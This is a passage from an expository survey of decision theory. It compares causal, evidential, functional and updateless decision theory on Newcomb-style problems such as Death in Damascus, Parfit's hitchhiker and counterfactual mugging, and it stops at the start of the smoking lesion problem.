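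A CDT agent notices that her choice has no effect on her twin's and that defecting earns her an extra $1,000 either way, so she defects. Her twin reasons the same way, so each gets $1,000.

In an FDT agent's graph, arrows run from *F* to both twins' acts. If she sets *F* to "cooperate", both twins cooperate and she gets $1,000,000. If she sets it to "defect", both defect and she gets $1,000. She therefore cooperates, and so does her twin. She never considers the other two cells of the table, because they would require one function to return two different outputs for the same input.

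EDT also recommends cooperating, because learning that one had cooperated would be good news. Lewis showed in 1979 that the problem has the same structure as Newcomb's. The twin's cooperation corresponds to the million in the closed box, and defecting corresponds to taking the extra $1,000.

Schwarz agrees that twins who cooperate do better than twins who defect, but he still thinks a selfish agent should defect. He would change what the agent wants so that she cooperates. Suppose she cared about her twin's winnings as much as her own. If her twin cooperated, she would then value cooperating at $2,000,000 and defecting at $1,001,000. If her twin defected, the values would be $1,001,000 and $2,000. Cooperating is better in both cases, so a CDT agent with these preferences would cooperate.

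This is a plausible account of how cooperative creatures could have evolved without following FDT. But it replaces the original problem with an easier one. The two sides still disagree about what an agent should do if she cares only about her own winnings and knows that her twin is just as selfish.

### Newcomb's problem without backward causation

Fiona, the FDT agent in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, uses a graph in which *F* takes the place of a predisposition that causes both her act and the prediction. One arrow runs from *F* to her act and another to the prediction, which determines what is in the closed box.

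The probability that the closed box is full is 0.99 if she sets *F* to "one box" and 0.01 if she sets it to "two boxes". Her expected values are therefore $990,000 and $11,000, so she takes one box. EDT gives the same figures by conditioning on the act.

Fiona's act and the prediction both depend on what her function returns. Given how good the predictor is, she thinks it would be a mistake to imagine one of them changing while the other stays the same. She doesn't believe that any signal travels back in time. The prediction came first, so her act can't change it, and no arrow runs from the act to the prediction.

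Schwarz objects to how Yudkowsky and Soares describe this reasoning. They often write as if the box would be full if Fiona took only that box. Schwarz says that if the box is in fact empty, the natural answer to "what would happen if you took just this box?" is that you would get an empty box. He allows that if the predictor is very reliable, the question may also have a back-tracking reading, on which you would get a million.

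He advises them to stop making claims about what would happen if the agent performed an act, and to say instead that she evaluates an act by supposing that FDT outputs it. This avoids an argument about English conditionals, but it leaves open why that supposition, rather than the supposition that she performs the act, should guide her choice.

Another common objection is that Fiona should take both boxes, because she is intelligent enough to know that she will take one and is therefore already 99% sure that the closed box is full. If she held that 99% fixed, she would value taking both boxes at $991,000 and taking only the closed box at $990,000.

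Fiona doesn't hold the box's contents fixed, because her confidence that the box is full comes only from expecting *F* to be "one box". To evaluate taking both, she has to imagine *F* being "two boxes", in which case the predictor would very probably have left the box empty. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to asking what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. We are certain that the theorem is true, but to answer the question we should expect some facts about elliptic curves to be different too. So Fiona can be nearly certain that the box is full and still calculate an expected payoff of $11,000 for taking both, because that figure is for a scenario she imagines only to make her choice.

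### Death in Damascus

In a story that Gibbard and Harper made famous, a man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, Death has perfectly predicted where the agent will be and has written the place in his appointment book. She survives only if she is somewhere else, and she values survival at $1,000,000. She must decide whether to stay where she is or flee to Aleppo, which costs $1,000.

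Let *s* be the agent's probability that she will stay. Since Death predicts perfectly, *s* is also her probability that he will be in Damascus. A CDT agent knows that her choice can't affect where he goes, so she uses the same *s* to evaluate both acts:

- Stay: (1 − *s*) × $1,000,000
- Flee: *s* × $1,000,000 − $1,000

Suppose she starts out 90% sure that she will stay. Staying is then worth $100,000 to her and fleeing $899,000, so she decides to flee. But now she expects to be in Aleppo, and therefore expects Death to be there too. If *s* falls to 0.1, staying is worth $900,000 and fleeing $99,000, so she wants to stay. Whenever she becomes confident about what she will do, CDT gives her a reason to do the opposite.

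Philosophers call an act ratifiable if it still has the highest expected utility once the agent supposes that she has chosen it. Neither staying nor fleeing is ratifiable here. This is awkward for those who think a CDT agent may perform only ratifiable acts. Schwarz has assumed that defenders of CDT should accept this condition.

Joyce proposed a way out in 2012, building on Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation. The agent shouldn't act on her first calculation, because its result is itself evidence. If fleeing looks better and she considers herself rational, she should become somewhat more confident that she will flee, and so that Death will be in Aleppo. She then recalculates. As long as she adjusts gradually and doesn't jump to certainty, she will eventually reach a point where the two acts look equally good:

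(1 − *s*) × $1,000,000 = *s* × $1,000,000 − $1,000

Solving this gives *s* = 0.5005, so she ends her deliberation 50.05% confident that she will stay. She leans slightly towards staying because the small extra risk of meeting Death in Damascus exactly offsets the $1,000 she would save by staying.

Causal decision theorists disagree about what she should do next. Joyce permits her to go to either city. Frank Arntzenius, who proposed a similar solution in 2008, thinks that at this point CDT tells her only what to believe. Levinstein and Soares assume that she tosses a mental coin whose bias matches her probabilities. They defended this in the 2017 version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* by arguing that her beliefs should be accurate on average. If she expects to stay 50.05% of the time in such cases, she should stay about that often.

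The mental coin doesn't help her escape, because Death can predict it too. An agent who uses it flees 49.95% of the time, wasting $499.50 on average, and dies every time. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is clearly irrational, since she knew throughout that Death would be wherever she went.

Under FDT, the agent stays in Damascus. If *F* is "stay", Death is in Damascus and she dies without paying anything. If *F* is "flee", Death is in Aleppo and she dies $1,000 poorer. Becoming confident that she will stay gives her no reason to change her mind, because whenever she imagines fleeing, she also imagines that Death's book lists Aleppo.

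Gibbard and Harper concluded that whichever city the man chose, he would have lived longer if he had gone to the other. FDT agents deny this because it assumes that a perfect predictor would have been wrong about the choice being considered.

### A coin that Death can't predict

Ahmed devised a variant in 2014 in which CDT's reasoning leads to a much larger loss. In Levinstein and Soares's version, the agent values her life at $1,000 and can now flee for free. She can also pay $1 for a truly random coin and use it to choose where she goes. Death can predict whether she will buy the coin, but not how it will land.

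If she doesn't buy the coin, she will certainly die. If she does, she has a 50% chance of surviving. But a CDT agent again treats Death's location as fixed. If she thinks he is equally likely to be in either city, staying and fleeing are each worth $500. If she thinks one city is more likely, choosing the other is worth more than $500. The coin gives her an even chance of avoiding Death wherever he is, but it costs $1, so buying it is worth only $499 and she doesn't.

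FDT and EDT both recommend buying the coin. In FDT's calculation, staying and fleeing are each worth nothing, because Death would have foreseen either, while buying the coin is worth $499. An FDT agent would pay any price below $500 for it.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the way a CDT agent chooses in this case doesn't match what she believes. She believes she will die if she refuses the coin, but she evaluates refusing it as if she had at least an even chance of surviving.

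Schwarz defends CDT in a blog post, *Dicing with death*, named after Ahmed's paper. He argues that the agent can't simply decide to stay or to flee, because each decision undermines itself. If she remains undecided, something other than deliberation will have to settle the matter, and to her the result will look random. So the case depends on what Death can predict. Schwarz sets the value of survival at 10 and the value of death at 0, and writes *d* for the price of the coin. At first sight, the average results are:

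| What Death can predict | CDT agent | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how indecision ends | 5 | 5 − *d* |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only how indecision ends | 0 | 5 − *d* |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

CDT does better in the first two rows. Ahmed's objection depends on the third, in which Death can foresee what an undecided agent will choose but not how the coin will land.

Schwarz then argues that CDT doesn't recommend indecision in that row. An undecided agent knows that Death will find her, so all of her options look better than remaining undecided. But if she becomes certain that she will buy the coin, going straight to Aleppo looks slightly better, since it offers the same chance of survival without the fee. No decision or state of indecision is stable, so CDT endorses none of them.

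Schwarz admits that this is "a little awkward", but he also finds it intuitive. Suppose that buying the coin meant losing both arms. EDT would still recommend buying it if survival were valuable enough, and so would FDT. An agent about to give up her arms could reflect that Death didn't know where the coin would send her, and that walking to Aleppo would give her the same chance of survival while letting her keep her arms. Schwarz suspects that people favour the coin because they assume that one of the options must be rational, and the other two clearly aren't.

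Schwarz suggests adding a rule for comparing unstable states if CDT has to recommend an option here. The agent could ask how good each state would look to her once she was in it. Deciding to buy the coin ranks best under this rule, so a CDT agent who followed it would buy the coin.

The same rule would also give FDT's answer in the original story, because an agent who has decided to stay expects to die without paying, while one who has decided to flee expects to die $1,000 poorer. So Schwarz has an answer to both cases. But the rule judges a decision by how good things look once the agent has made it, which treats the decision as evidence, as EDT does. CDT would avoid the bad results only by using EDT's method whenever its own doesn't settle the choice.

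One can accept that CDT sometimes gives the wrong answer without accepting FDT. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment holds that Newcomb cases support CDT and that some of Ahmed's examples support EDT. He proposes a different theory to account for both.

### Dominance, and a mountain worth climbing

Yudkowsky and Soares think the dominance argument for two-boxing already assumes CDT's way of imagining alternatives, because it changes the agent's act while holding the prediction fixed. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator adding 6288 and 1048 displays 3159, even though the sum is still 7336.

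Schwarz denies that causal decision theorists imagine anything so strange. When they consider what would happen if someone took one box, they imagine that her decision function returns "one box" and that the contents of the box are the same as they actually are. This is possible if the predictor can make mistakes, as Newcomb's predictor does 1% of the time. The calculator comparison is more convincing for a predictor that is never wrong.

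FDT has its own version of dominance, in which one output dominates another if switching to it is sometimes better and never worse, *holding fixed how other things depend on the function*. If Newcomb's predictor were perfect, one-boxing would dominate two-boxing in this sense, since the only possible results would be $1,000,000 and $1,000. With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing is better on average, but neither choice dominates, because two-boxing earns more when the predictor is wrong.

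EDT also has a version of dominance, in which one act dominates another if it would be better news. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that dominance can't settle which theory is right, because each theory has its own definition of it.

Levinstein and Soares designed a case to show that the best option can be one that CDT's version of dominance rules out. In Death on Olympus, the agent can stay in Damascus, travel to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Death has predicted where she will be. If she is anywhere else she will live forever, which she values at $1,000. If she dies on Olympus she gets to talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her. Subtracting the cost of the climb, her payoffs in dollars are:

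| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Wherever Death is, the agent would do better in either city than on the mountain. Both cities therefore dominate climbing, so CDT forbids it. A CDT agent goes to Aleppo or stays in Damascus, meets Death there, and gets nothing.

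An FDT agent assumes that Death will be in whichever place her decision function selects, so she compares only the payoffs on the diagonal of the table. Those are 0 for Aleppo, 0 for Damascus and 500 for Olympus, so she climbs Olympus. An EDT agent also climbs, but Levinstein and Soares think EDT is right only by luck, because it would have treated any other correlation the same way.

If Death is equally accurate about all three places, climbing still has the highest expected value under FDT as long as he is right more than about 67% of the time.

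In the earlier cases, causal decision theorists could disagree about how deliberation should end. Settling that disagreement doesn't help them here, because no probabilities about Death's location make climbing look better than going to a city. Levinstein and Soares conclude that every standard version of CDT must reject the climb. The only possible exception they mentioned in 2017 was Wolfgang Spohn's unusual version, which also recommends one-boxing.

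Schwarz's suggested rule for unstable states would create a problem for CDT in this case. If Death can also predict how indecision will end, none of the agent's options is stable. An agent who has decided to climb expects 500, and one who has decided on either city expects nothing, so the rule ranks climbing first. A causal decision theorist who wants to use the rule to explain why one should buy the coin must either accept climbing, which is a dominated act, or justify applying the rule to the coin case but not to this one.

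## Choosing a policy before looking at the evidence

In the cases so far, the agent chooses without seeing what the predictor has done. One-boxing is harder to defend when she can see it. If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and the agent sees a million dollars in one of them, she should take both boxes according to CDT and EDT, but leave the $1,000 behind according to UDT and FDT.

They recommend this because they evaluate her choice using her prior. She works out which policy was best given what she believed before she looked, and then does what that policy prescribes for what she saw.

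### Dai's first version

Dai set out the first version of UDT in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong. Yudkowsky had not yet published TDT, and Dai tried to combine ideas from discussions there with some of his own.

Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, S, with access to its own source code. S receives an input X, a string containing all its memories and sensory information, and must return an output Y. He asks what would follow if S returned Y on that input instead of some other output Z.

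If S returns Y on input X, any program that runs S on X will receive Y. Other programs may instead contain a different routine that always gives the same output as S, and that routine will also return Y. A good predictor's model of an agent is a routine of this kind.

Dai treats the physical universe as a program that runs S somewhere inside it. Since the agent doesn't know which universe she is in, she has preferences about many such programs. She decides as follows:

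1. She starts with a list of possible world programs, a prior over them, and a utility function that scores the ways they might run.
2. Given an input X, she considers each possible output Y and estimates how all of the programs would run if S returned Y on input X.
3. She returns the output with the highest expected utility.

Unlike a Bayesian, she never rules out the worlds that conflict with X or rescales the probabilities of the rest. Often this makes no difference. If a world never gives S the input X, and nothing in it depends on what S would do with X, that world adds the same amount to the score of every output, so she can ignore it. But a world that never gives S the input X still affects her choice if a predictor there bases its actions on what S would do with X, even though she can infer from X that she isn't in that world.

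Dai uses an urn to show that this procedure can reproduce ordinary learning. The urn holds five red and five white balls, and before each draw the algorithm has to state the probability that the ball will be red. A logarithmic rule scores its forecasts. The best policy is to divide the number of red balls left by the total number left, so the first forecast is 5/10, and after one red ball the next is 4/9. A Bayesian would give the same forecasts, but Dai's algorithm reaches them by choosing whichever rule for turning past draws into forecasts scores best on average over all possible orders of draws.

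He acknowledged two large gaps in the theory. The algorithm relies on a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to estimate what follows from its own output, and nobody knew how to build one. Nobody knew how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs, either.

### Copies that have to choose differently

Dai's first version chooses a single output for the input it has received. In 2010 he found a problem it seemed unable to solve.

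Omega, the superintelligent predictor, tells you that it has copied you and given the two copies the numbers 1 and 2. Your number is 1. Each copy must choose A or B without communicating. If they choose differently, each gets $10, and otherwise they get nothing.

You need to know what choosing A implies about the choice of the copy with the other number. If it implies that the copy also chooses A, then choosing B implies that the copy chooses B, and you earn nothing either way. If the copy instead always does the opposite of what you do, A and B both appear to earn $10, so you may as well pick A. But the copy reasons the same way and also picks A, so you both get nothing.

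Dai's solution was to set the input aside at first and compare whole policies. There are four:

| Policy | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | A | $0 |
| Second | B | B | $0 |
| Third | A | B | $10 |
| Fourth | B | A | $10 |

The last two policies are equally good. Neither copy has used its number yet, so both perform exactly the same calculation and break the tie in the same way. If they settle on the third policy, each copy then looks up its number, and copy 1 chooses A while copy 2 chooses B.

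This second version is known as UDT 1.1, and the first as UDT 1.0. One can give a UDT 1.0 agent beliefs about its copy that happen to produce the right pair of choices, but nothing in the theory ensures that it will have them. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the new rule as a formula. For each policy *f*, the agent calculates

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) × U(*E*),

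where the sum runs over all the possible histories *E* of the world programs. U(*E*) is the utility of a history, and M(*f*, *E*) is the probability that the agent's mathematical intuition gives to that history if she follows *f*. She finds the best policy once, and from then on only has to look up what it prescribes for each input.

The AI Alignment Forum's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* presents both versions as changes to EDT. In the notation used above for CDT and FDT, where V is the utility of the outcome, the three rules are:

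- **EDT:** choose the act *a* that maximises E(V | Act = *a*, Obs = *x*).
- **UDT 1.0:** choose the output *a* that maximises E(V | S(*x*) = *a*).
- **UDT 1.1:** choose the policy *f* that maximises E(V | S = *f*), then do *f*(*x*).

The simpler FDT formula also compares single outputs, so it has the same difficulty with the two copies. The version Yudkowsky and Soares prefer avoids this difficulty by comparing policies.

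Comparing policies takes an enormous amount of computation. An agent who makes ten yes-or-no observations before choosing between two acts could have seen any of 1,024 sequences. She therefore has 2^1024 policies to compare, a number with 309 digits. UDT 1.1 gives a standard for what an ideal agent would do, but nobody could run it as written.

### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

Suppose both boxes are transparent. The predictor, who is again right 99% of the time, put $1,000,000 in the second box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. Otherwise she left it empty. The agent arrives and sees that the second box is full.

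A CDT agent takes both boxes, since she would get $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. An EDT agent does the same. In the original problem, one-boxing was good evidence that the box was full, but here she can already see that it is.

A UDT agent compares four policies, because she has to decide what to do if she sees a full box and what to do if she sees an empty one. The box is full with probability 0.99 if her policy is to take only that box when she sees it full, and with probability 0.01 if her policy is to take both boxes in that case.

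| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Expected value by the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take one | Take one | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one | $10,010 |

Her choice on seeing an empty box hardly affects how much a policy is worth. A policy of taking only the million-dollar box when it is full is worth at least $990,000 on average. A policy of taking both boxes when it is full is worth $10,010 from the rare occasions when the predictor errs in her favour, and up to $990 more from the open box on the other occasions. So a UDT agent who sees the million dollars follows the best policy and leaves the $1,000.

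FDT gives the same advice. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, the observation identifies which output she is choosing, but the figures above result only if she does not also condition on having seen the full box. If she did, she would treat the box as full whichever output she supposed, and taking both boxes would come out $1,000 ahead. An FDT agent therefore leaves out her knowledge that the million is there when she estimates how likely the box is to be full.

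Schwarz thinks this is the wrong way to treat what one knows. He thinks the agent should take both boxes because this guarantees her $1,000 more than taking one, even though one-boxers usually leave with far more money.

A defender of UDT can reply that agents who would take both boxes rarely see a full box. That is true, and it explains why taking both boxes is a bad policy, but it doesn't show that this agent, who has already seen the money, would gain anything by leaving the $1,000 behind.

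### Parfit's hitchhiker

A less artificial story from the philosopher Derek Parfit has the same structure. An agent is dying in the desert when a driver stops. He will take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and give it to him. He can't enforce the agreement, but he is very good at telling whether people mean to keep their word.

Suppose he is right 99% of the time and survival is worth $1,000,000 to her, with death set at zero. By her prior, a policy of paying is worth 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010, and a policy of refusing is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000.

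Arriving in the city corresponds to seeing the full box, and keeping the $1,000 corresponds to taking both boxes. Once in the city, a CDT agent would not pay, because paying can't cause a rescue that has already happened. An EDT agent would not pay either, because she already knows that she was rescued. UDT and FDT agents would pay. Yudkowsky and Soares treat FDT's performance on this problem as one of its main advantages, since it does better than both CDT and EDT.

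Many people who would take both transparent boxes feel that the hitchhiker ought to pay. Some of this feeling may have nothing to do with decision theory. She made a promise, the driver saved her life, and other people may hear about it if she cheats him. To test the theories, we have to assume that she cares about none of this. Then it is less obvious that she should pay, and the case for paying depends on the value of the policy.

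### Counterfactual mugging

The one-boxer's policy earns them a million dollars, and the hitchhiker's policy saves their life. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Vladimir Nesov (2009) described a case in which the agent pays and gets nothing.

Omega, which never lies, tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, and Omega now asks you for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay the $100 on tails. You had not heard of the game before the toss and will never meet Omega again. Should you pay?

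Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. If Omega is fallible but equally accurate about payers and refusers, paying is still the better policy as long as Omega is right more than 50.5% of the time.

Nesov deliberately made it hard to say yes. You learn about the game only after the toss, so you can't have made an explicit precommitment, such as a contract to forfeit $1,000 if you refuse. He also stipulates that the coin is deterministic, so even if there are many parallel worlds, it landed tails in nearly all of them, and few or no other versions of you received the $10,000.

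Dai used the case as his first example and wrote it as a short program, with heads and tails swapped. The algorithm starts with a balance of $100. In one branch it can hand this over, and in the other Omega adds $10,000 if its model of the algorithm pays. An algorithm that pays ends with $5,050 on average, and one that refuses always ends with $100, so the difference is the same $4,950 as Nesov's.

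In the comments on Nesov's post, one reader offered a more familiar version. A company is selling the last two tickets, at $100 each, in a lottery with a $10,000 prize. You are out, so your friend Bob buys one for you with his own money, and it loses. Most people would pay him back, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. Other readers objected that you have a continuing friendship with Bob and want him to do such favours again. It was also unclear whether Bob would have kept the winnings if he had expected you not to repay him, and Omega's offer depends entirely on that condition.

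CDT and EDT agents refuse to pay once they know how the coin landed, while UDT agents pay. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* describes TDT's answer as undefined, although it reports an argument by Yudkowsky that one should pay if the game will be repeated. Nesov's version is not repeated. If a TDT agent conditions on tails before comparing her outputs, the heads branch has no weight in the comparison, so she has no reason to give up $100. In 2009 Yudkowsky thought that one ought to pay, but he didn't have a general algorithm that gave this result.

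FDT and UDT both recommend paying in the counterfactual mugging. An FDT agent's output for "the coin landed tails" affects Omega's prediction in the heads branch, and she doesn't rule that branch out before she calculates. The two theories differ in how the agent supposes that her function has a certain output. In FDT, she intervenes on a variable in a causal graph, while in UDT, she conditions on the output, as she would in EDT. The Alignment Forum's entry quotes Soares as saying that Dai doesn't endorse using causal graphs for this purpose.

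### Binding, looking and rewriting

Supporters of UDT and FDT give three main arguments for acting on a calculation that leaves out something the agent knows. All three appeal to what the agent herself would want at some other time.

The first is about precommitment. A CDT agent who hears about the mugging early enough will bind herself to pay, just as she would bind herself to one-box. A UDT agent is supposed to behave as if she had already made every commitment she would have liked to make, without having to think of them all beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar claim for FDT agents, who don't need to bind themselves because they can "adopt the optimal predisposition on the fly".

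How early is early enough? The Alignment Forum's entry supposes that Omega makes its prediction by scanning the agent and simulating her. The answers then depend on when someone offers the agent a chance to commit:

| When the agent can commit | CDT | EDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| After the scan, before she learns the result of the toss | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
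| After she learns that it was tails | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

CDT changes its advice when the agent can no longer affect the scan, and EDT changes its advice when she learns how the coin landed. (EDT's answer in the second row assumes that she regards her decision as strongly correlated with the simulation's.)

Schwarz doesn't think that the value of binding oneself shows what it is rational to do when one isn't bound. Someone who binds her future self turns that self into an automaton that carries out a plan instead of deciding based on its information and goals. So a CDT agent can consistently recommend binding oneself and deny that a free agent should act as the automaton would.

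Schwarz also describes a two-stage version of Newcomb's problem in which an agent shouldn't bind her later choices even if she can. When she makes the choices one at a time, she can rationally intend to one-box, and the closed box is then certain to contain $100. If she controls both choices at once, she can rationally intend only to randomise, and the box then has just a 50% chance of containing the money. He attributes the difference to the predictor, which offers better options to agents who choose separately. On this view, whether an agent benefits from binding herself depends on what the predictor rewards.

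Philosophers had argued about binding before UDT existed. In 2004 Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne described agents whom standard decision theory leads, step by step, into disastrous sequences of choices. They defended the theory by arguing that a rule isn't at fault if it leads to disaster only when agents can't bind themselves. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that this defense has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and that we should reject it. If he is right, we can't defend CDT by saying that an agent who loses the $10,000 was unable to sign a contract in time.

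The second argument is that EDT agents will pay to avoid free information, which one would expect to be harmless because an agent can always ignore it. Suppose that an EDT agent can see inside Newcomb's boxes unless she puts on a blindfold, and that the predictor foresees whether she will. With the blindfold on, she faces the original problem, takes one box and expects $990,000. Without it, she will take both boxes, and so expects $11,000. She would therefore pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold. In Wells's game, EDT agents similarly pay $2,000 to avoid seeing a light.

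Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT agents never give information a negative value. For an agent who compares policies, the reason is that she can look at the information and still follow the policy of doing the same thing whatever she sees. Looking therefore can't make her best policy worse, as long as the predictor responds only to her policy and doesn't punish her for looking.

This argument is more damaging to EDT than to CDT. A CDT agent wouldn't pay for the blindfold, because she takes both boxes with or without it and expects to leave with very little either way.

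The third argument is that an agent with a good decision theory should choose to keep it. If a CDT agent could rewrite her own decision procedure before Omega's scan, she would replace it with one that pays. According to the Alignment Forum's entry, this argument is especially important for AI systems, which may be able to modify themselves or build successors. A system that wants to change how it decides has a reason to modify itself, which is risky. Its designers would also have spent their effort on a procedure the system was going to discard.

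But a CDT agent wouldn't rewrite herself into a UDT agent. Suppose she does the rewriting at noon on Monday. She has a reason to become someone who pays if Omega scans her on Tuesday, because the change will affect that scan. The change can't affect a scan Omega made on Sunday, so her new procedure will refuse to pay in that case, while a UDT agent would pay in both. The argument therefore shows that a CDT agent wouldn't endorse CDT when there are predictors around, but not that she would endorse UDT.

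### Whether changing one's mind is irrational

All three arguments assume that something has gone wrong if an agent's later choices conflict with what she wanted earlier. In a standard example from economics, someone who discounts the future hyperbolically may prefer $200 in a year and a week to $100 in a year, but when the year is up, she would rather have $100 now than $200 in a week. Only time has passed, and most people would call this reversal a defect. It is called dynamic inconsistency, and the Alignment Forum's entry describes UDT as a way of removing it.

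Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* defines the opposite ideal, dynamic consistency, as the requirement that a plan be rationally choosable if and only if it is rationally implementable. A plan is choosable if an agent who was sure to follow it could rationally settle on it in advance. It is implementable if she could rationally follow it at each point where she has a choice. CDT and EDT agents violate this requirement in the mugging because they could rationally plan in advance to pay, but can't rationally pay when Omega asks for the money.

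A causal decision theorist can answer that the mugging is unlike hyperbolic discounting because the agent's desires stay the same throughout. Her situation has changed, since she can no longer influence the scan and has learned that she is in the losing branch. It would be odd to insist that these new facts should make no difference.

In January it may be sensible to pay $100 to insure your house against fire for the year. If you forgot to buy the insurance and the house is still standing in December, it would be absurd to send the company $100 for the past year. A supporter of UDT would say this comparison leaves out the most important part of the mugging, which is the prediction. Suppose the company could foresee who would send the money in December and would have covered exactly those people. Then your willingness to pay protected you all year, even though you turned out not to need it.

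The supporter can add, as Demski did in the sandwich example, that a plan can already allow for what one might learn. In the mugging, the best plan differs from the choice that looks best later because something else in the world responds to the plan.

Both sides can accept this diagnosis. Supporters of UDT take it to show that CDT agents overlook part of what their choices determine. Causal decision theorists take it to show that the benefit comes from having a certain disposition at the time of the scan, and that acting on the disposition afterwards brings only a loss. If we assess acts and characters separately, as MacAskill proposes, we can say that the person who pays has an excellent character but has wasted $100. In his Bomb case, acting on the policy means a painful death, which makes it much harder to accept that the agent should do so.

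*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that people find this advice absurd partly because of how its supporters present it. The essay treats paying as something like cooperating with one's past self, and places the reason for paying outside decision theory. This may make paying easier to understand. It also lets a causal decision theorist agree without giving up CDT, since she could care about honoring her earlier self's commitments. But the person in Nesov's story never made a plan, so she would have to honor a commitment that her earlier self would have made but didn't.

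### Older theories of plans and dispositions

Several philosophers had already argued that an agent should sometimes judge a choice by the plan or disposition behind it.

In 1990 Edward McClennen defended what he called resolute choice. A resolute agent adopts the plan that looks best at the outset and later follows it because she resolved to, even if she would choose differently if she were deciding afresh. She needs no external device to bind her. But she must first adopt a plan, whereas a UDT agent follows the policy she would have adopted, even if she never considered the matter beforehand.

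David Gauthier held that it can be rational for people to carry out an assurance they have given, such as a promise to return a favour. By 1994 his test was roughly whether the agent still does better by carrying out her plan than she would have done without it. Paying passes this test for the hitchhiker, who is $1,000 poorer but alive, but fails it for the victim of the mugging, who is $100 poorer than if she had never been willing to pay. So someone can accept the hitchhiker's reasons for paying and still refuse to pay Omega.

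Justin Fisher proposed a theory that evaluates dispositions first and then recommends the acts that the best disposition would produce. Meacham came closest to UDT by suggesting that an agent follow the strategy she ranks highest using her initial probabilities. Evidence she acquires later determines where she is in the strategy but doesn't change how she ranks it.

Wolfgang Spohn instead kept the causal framework but included the agent's own decision situation in the causal graph, and concluded that causal decision theorists should take one box. Levinstein and Soares mention related ideas in Spohn, Meacham and Gauthier. UDT and FDT add to these theories an explanation of why the policy matters, namely that other things in the world compute or model the function that the agent computes.

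### Which prior counts

A theory on which an agent should follow her prior has to specify which prior. In the comments on Nesov's post, one reader described a dilemma. If the agent uses the probabilities she had before she knew anything about Omega, it is unclear why beliefs that old and uninformed should govern what she does now. If she uses the probabilities she has after hearing Omega's speech, she already knows the coin landed tails, and paying only loses her $100. To get the answer that UDT's supporters want, she has to choose a point between the two, at which she knows the rules of the game but not the result.

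Another reader invented No-mega, a being as trustworthy as Omega that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If you judge by a prior that gives both beings some chance of appearing, whether you should pay Omega depends on the odds. Let *p* be the probability of meeting No-mega instead of Omega. A policy of paying is worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth *p* × $10,000, so paying is better only if *p* is below about 33%.

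Some readers replied that you should give Omega more weight because Omega is standing in front of you and No-mega isn't. This looks like updating on the evidence, which the theory rules out. A better reply is that your policy could be to pay in exactly the situation Nesov describes and refuse whenever you have reason to suspect that No-mega is involved. But this doesn't help if No-mega rewards people for refusing in exactly Nesov's situation. The right policy then depends on the prior probabilities of the two beings, even if you are now certain which of them you have met.

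Nesov's deterministic coin raises the same problem in another form. If physics fixed the result long before the toss, the 50% chance of heads only describes what the agent didn't know. An agent whose prior included enough physics to predict the coin would give heads a probability of zero and would refuse. At the other extreme, someone who knew less than we do might give a high probability to worlds that we know don't exist, and UDT would have her make sacrifices for the sake of those worlds. With Nesov's payoffs, she should pay $100 whenever her prior gave the winning branch a probability above 1/101. (The puzzle gets worse if Omega uses an unfamiliar mathematical fact in place of a coin, since it isn't clear that a prior should be uncertain about mathematics at all.)

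In the textbook cases, whoever writes the problem gives the agent a prior that fully describes the game, including how accurate the predictor is and how it responds to every policy. Real agents have to learn most of this from experience, which means using evidence to decide which policies are good. People also have no definite prior from before their first observation to go back to, and choosing one involves judgements that UDT was supposed to make unnecessary.

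In a 2023 post, *UDT Shows That Decision Theory Is More Puzzling Than Ever*, Dai wrote that he was no longer sure UDT was even on the right track. One of his worries was that UDT's utility function ranks ways the world programs could run without saying which person in them is the agent, while people care especially about themselves. Someone who does may not care how things go for the version of her who would have won the coin toss. Another worry was that UDT gives the agent her own source code and a complete record of her inputs. Human beings have neither, and Dai did not know how they should work out what else depends on their decisions.

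## Common causes, and which correlations count

To follow FDT or UDT, an agent has to know which facts would be different if her decision function returned something else. Many facts correlate with her choice without depending on it. In Nozick's example, a gene would explain both a scholar's love of study and his early death. Decision theorists now usually illustrate such cases with an example about smoking.

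### The smoking lesion

Yudkowsky and Soares credit the smoking lesion problem to Brian Skyrms (1980). In their version, smoking is harmless, but some people have an arterial lesion that makes them love smoking and gives them a 99% chance of fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion have a 1% chance. An agent must decide whether to smoke, and she can't find out whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

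| | She survives | She dies of cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Smoke | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

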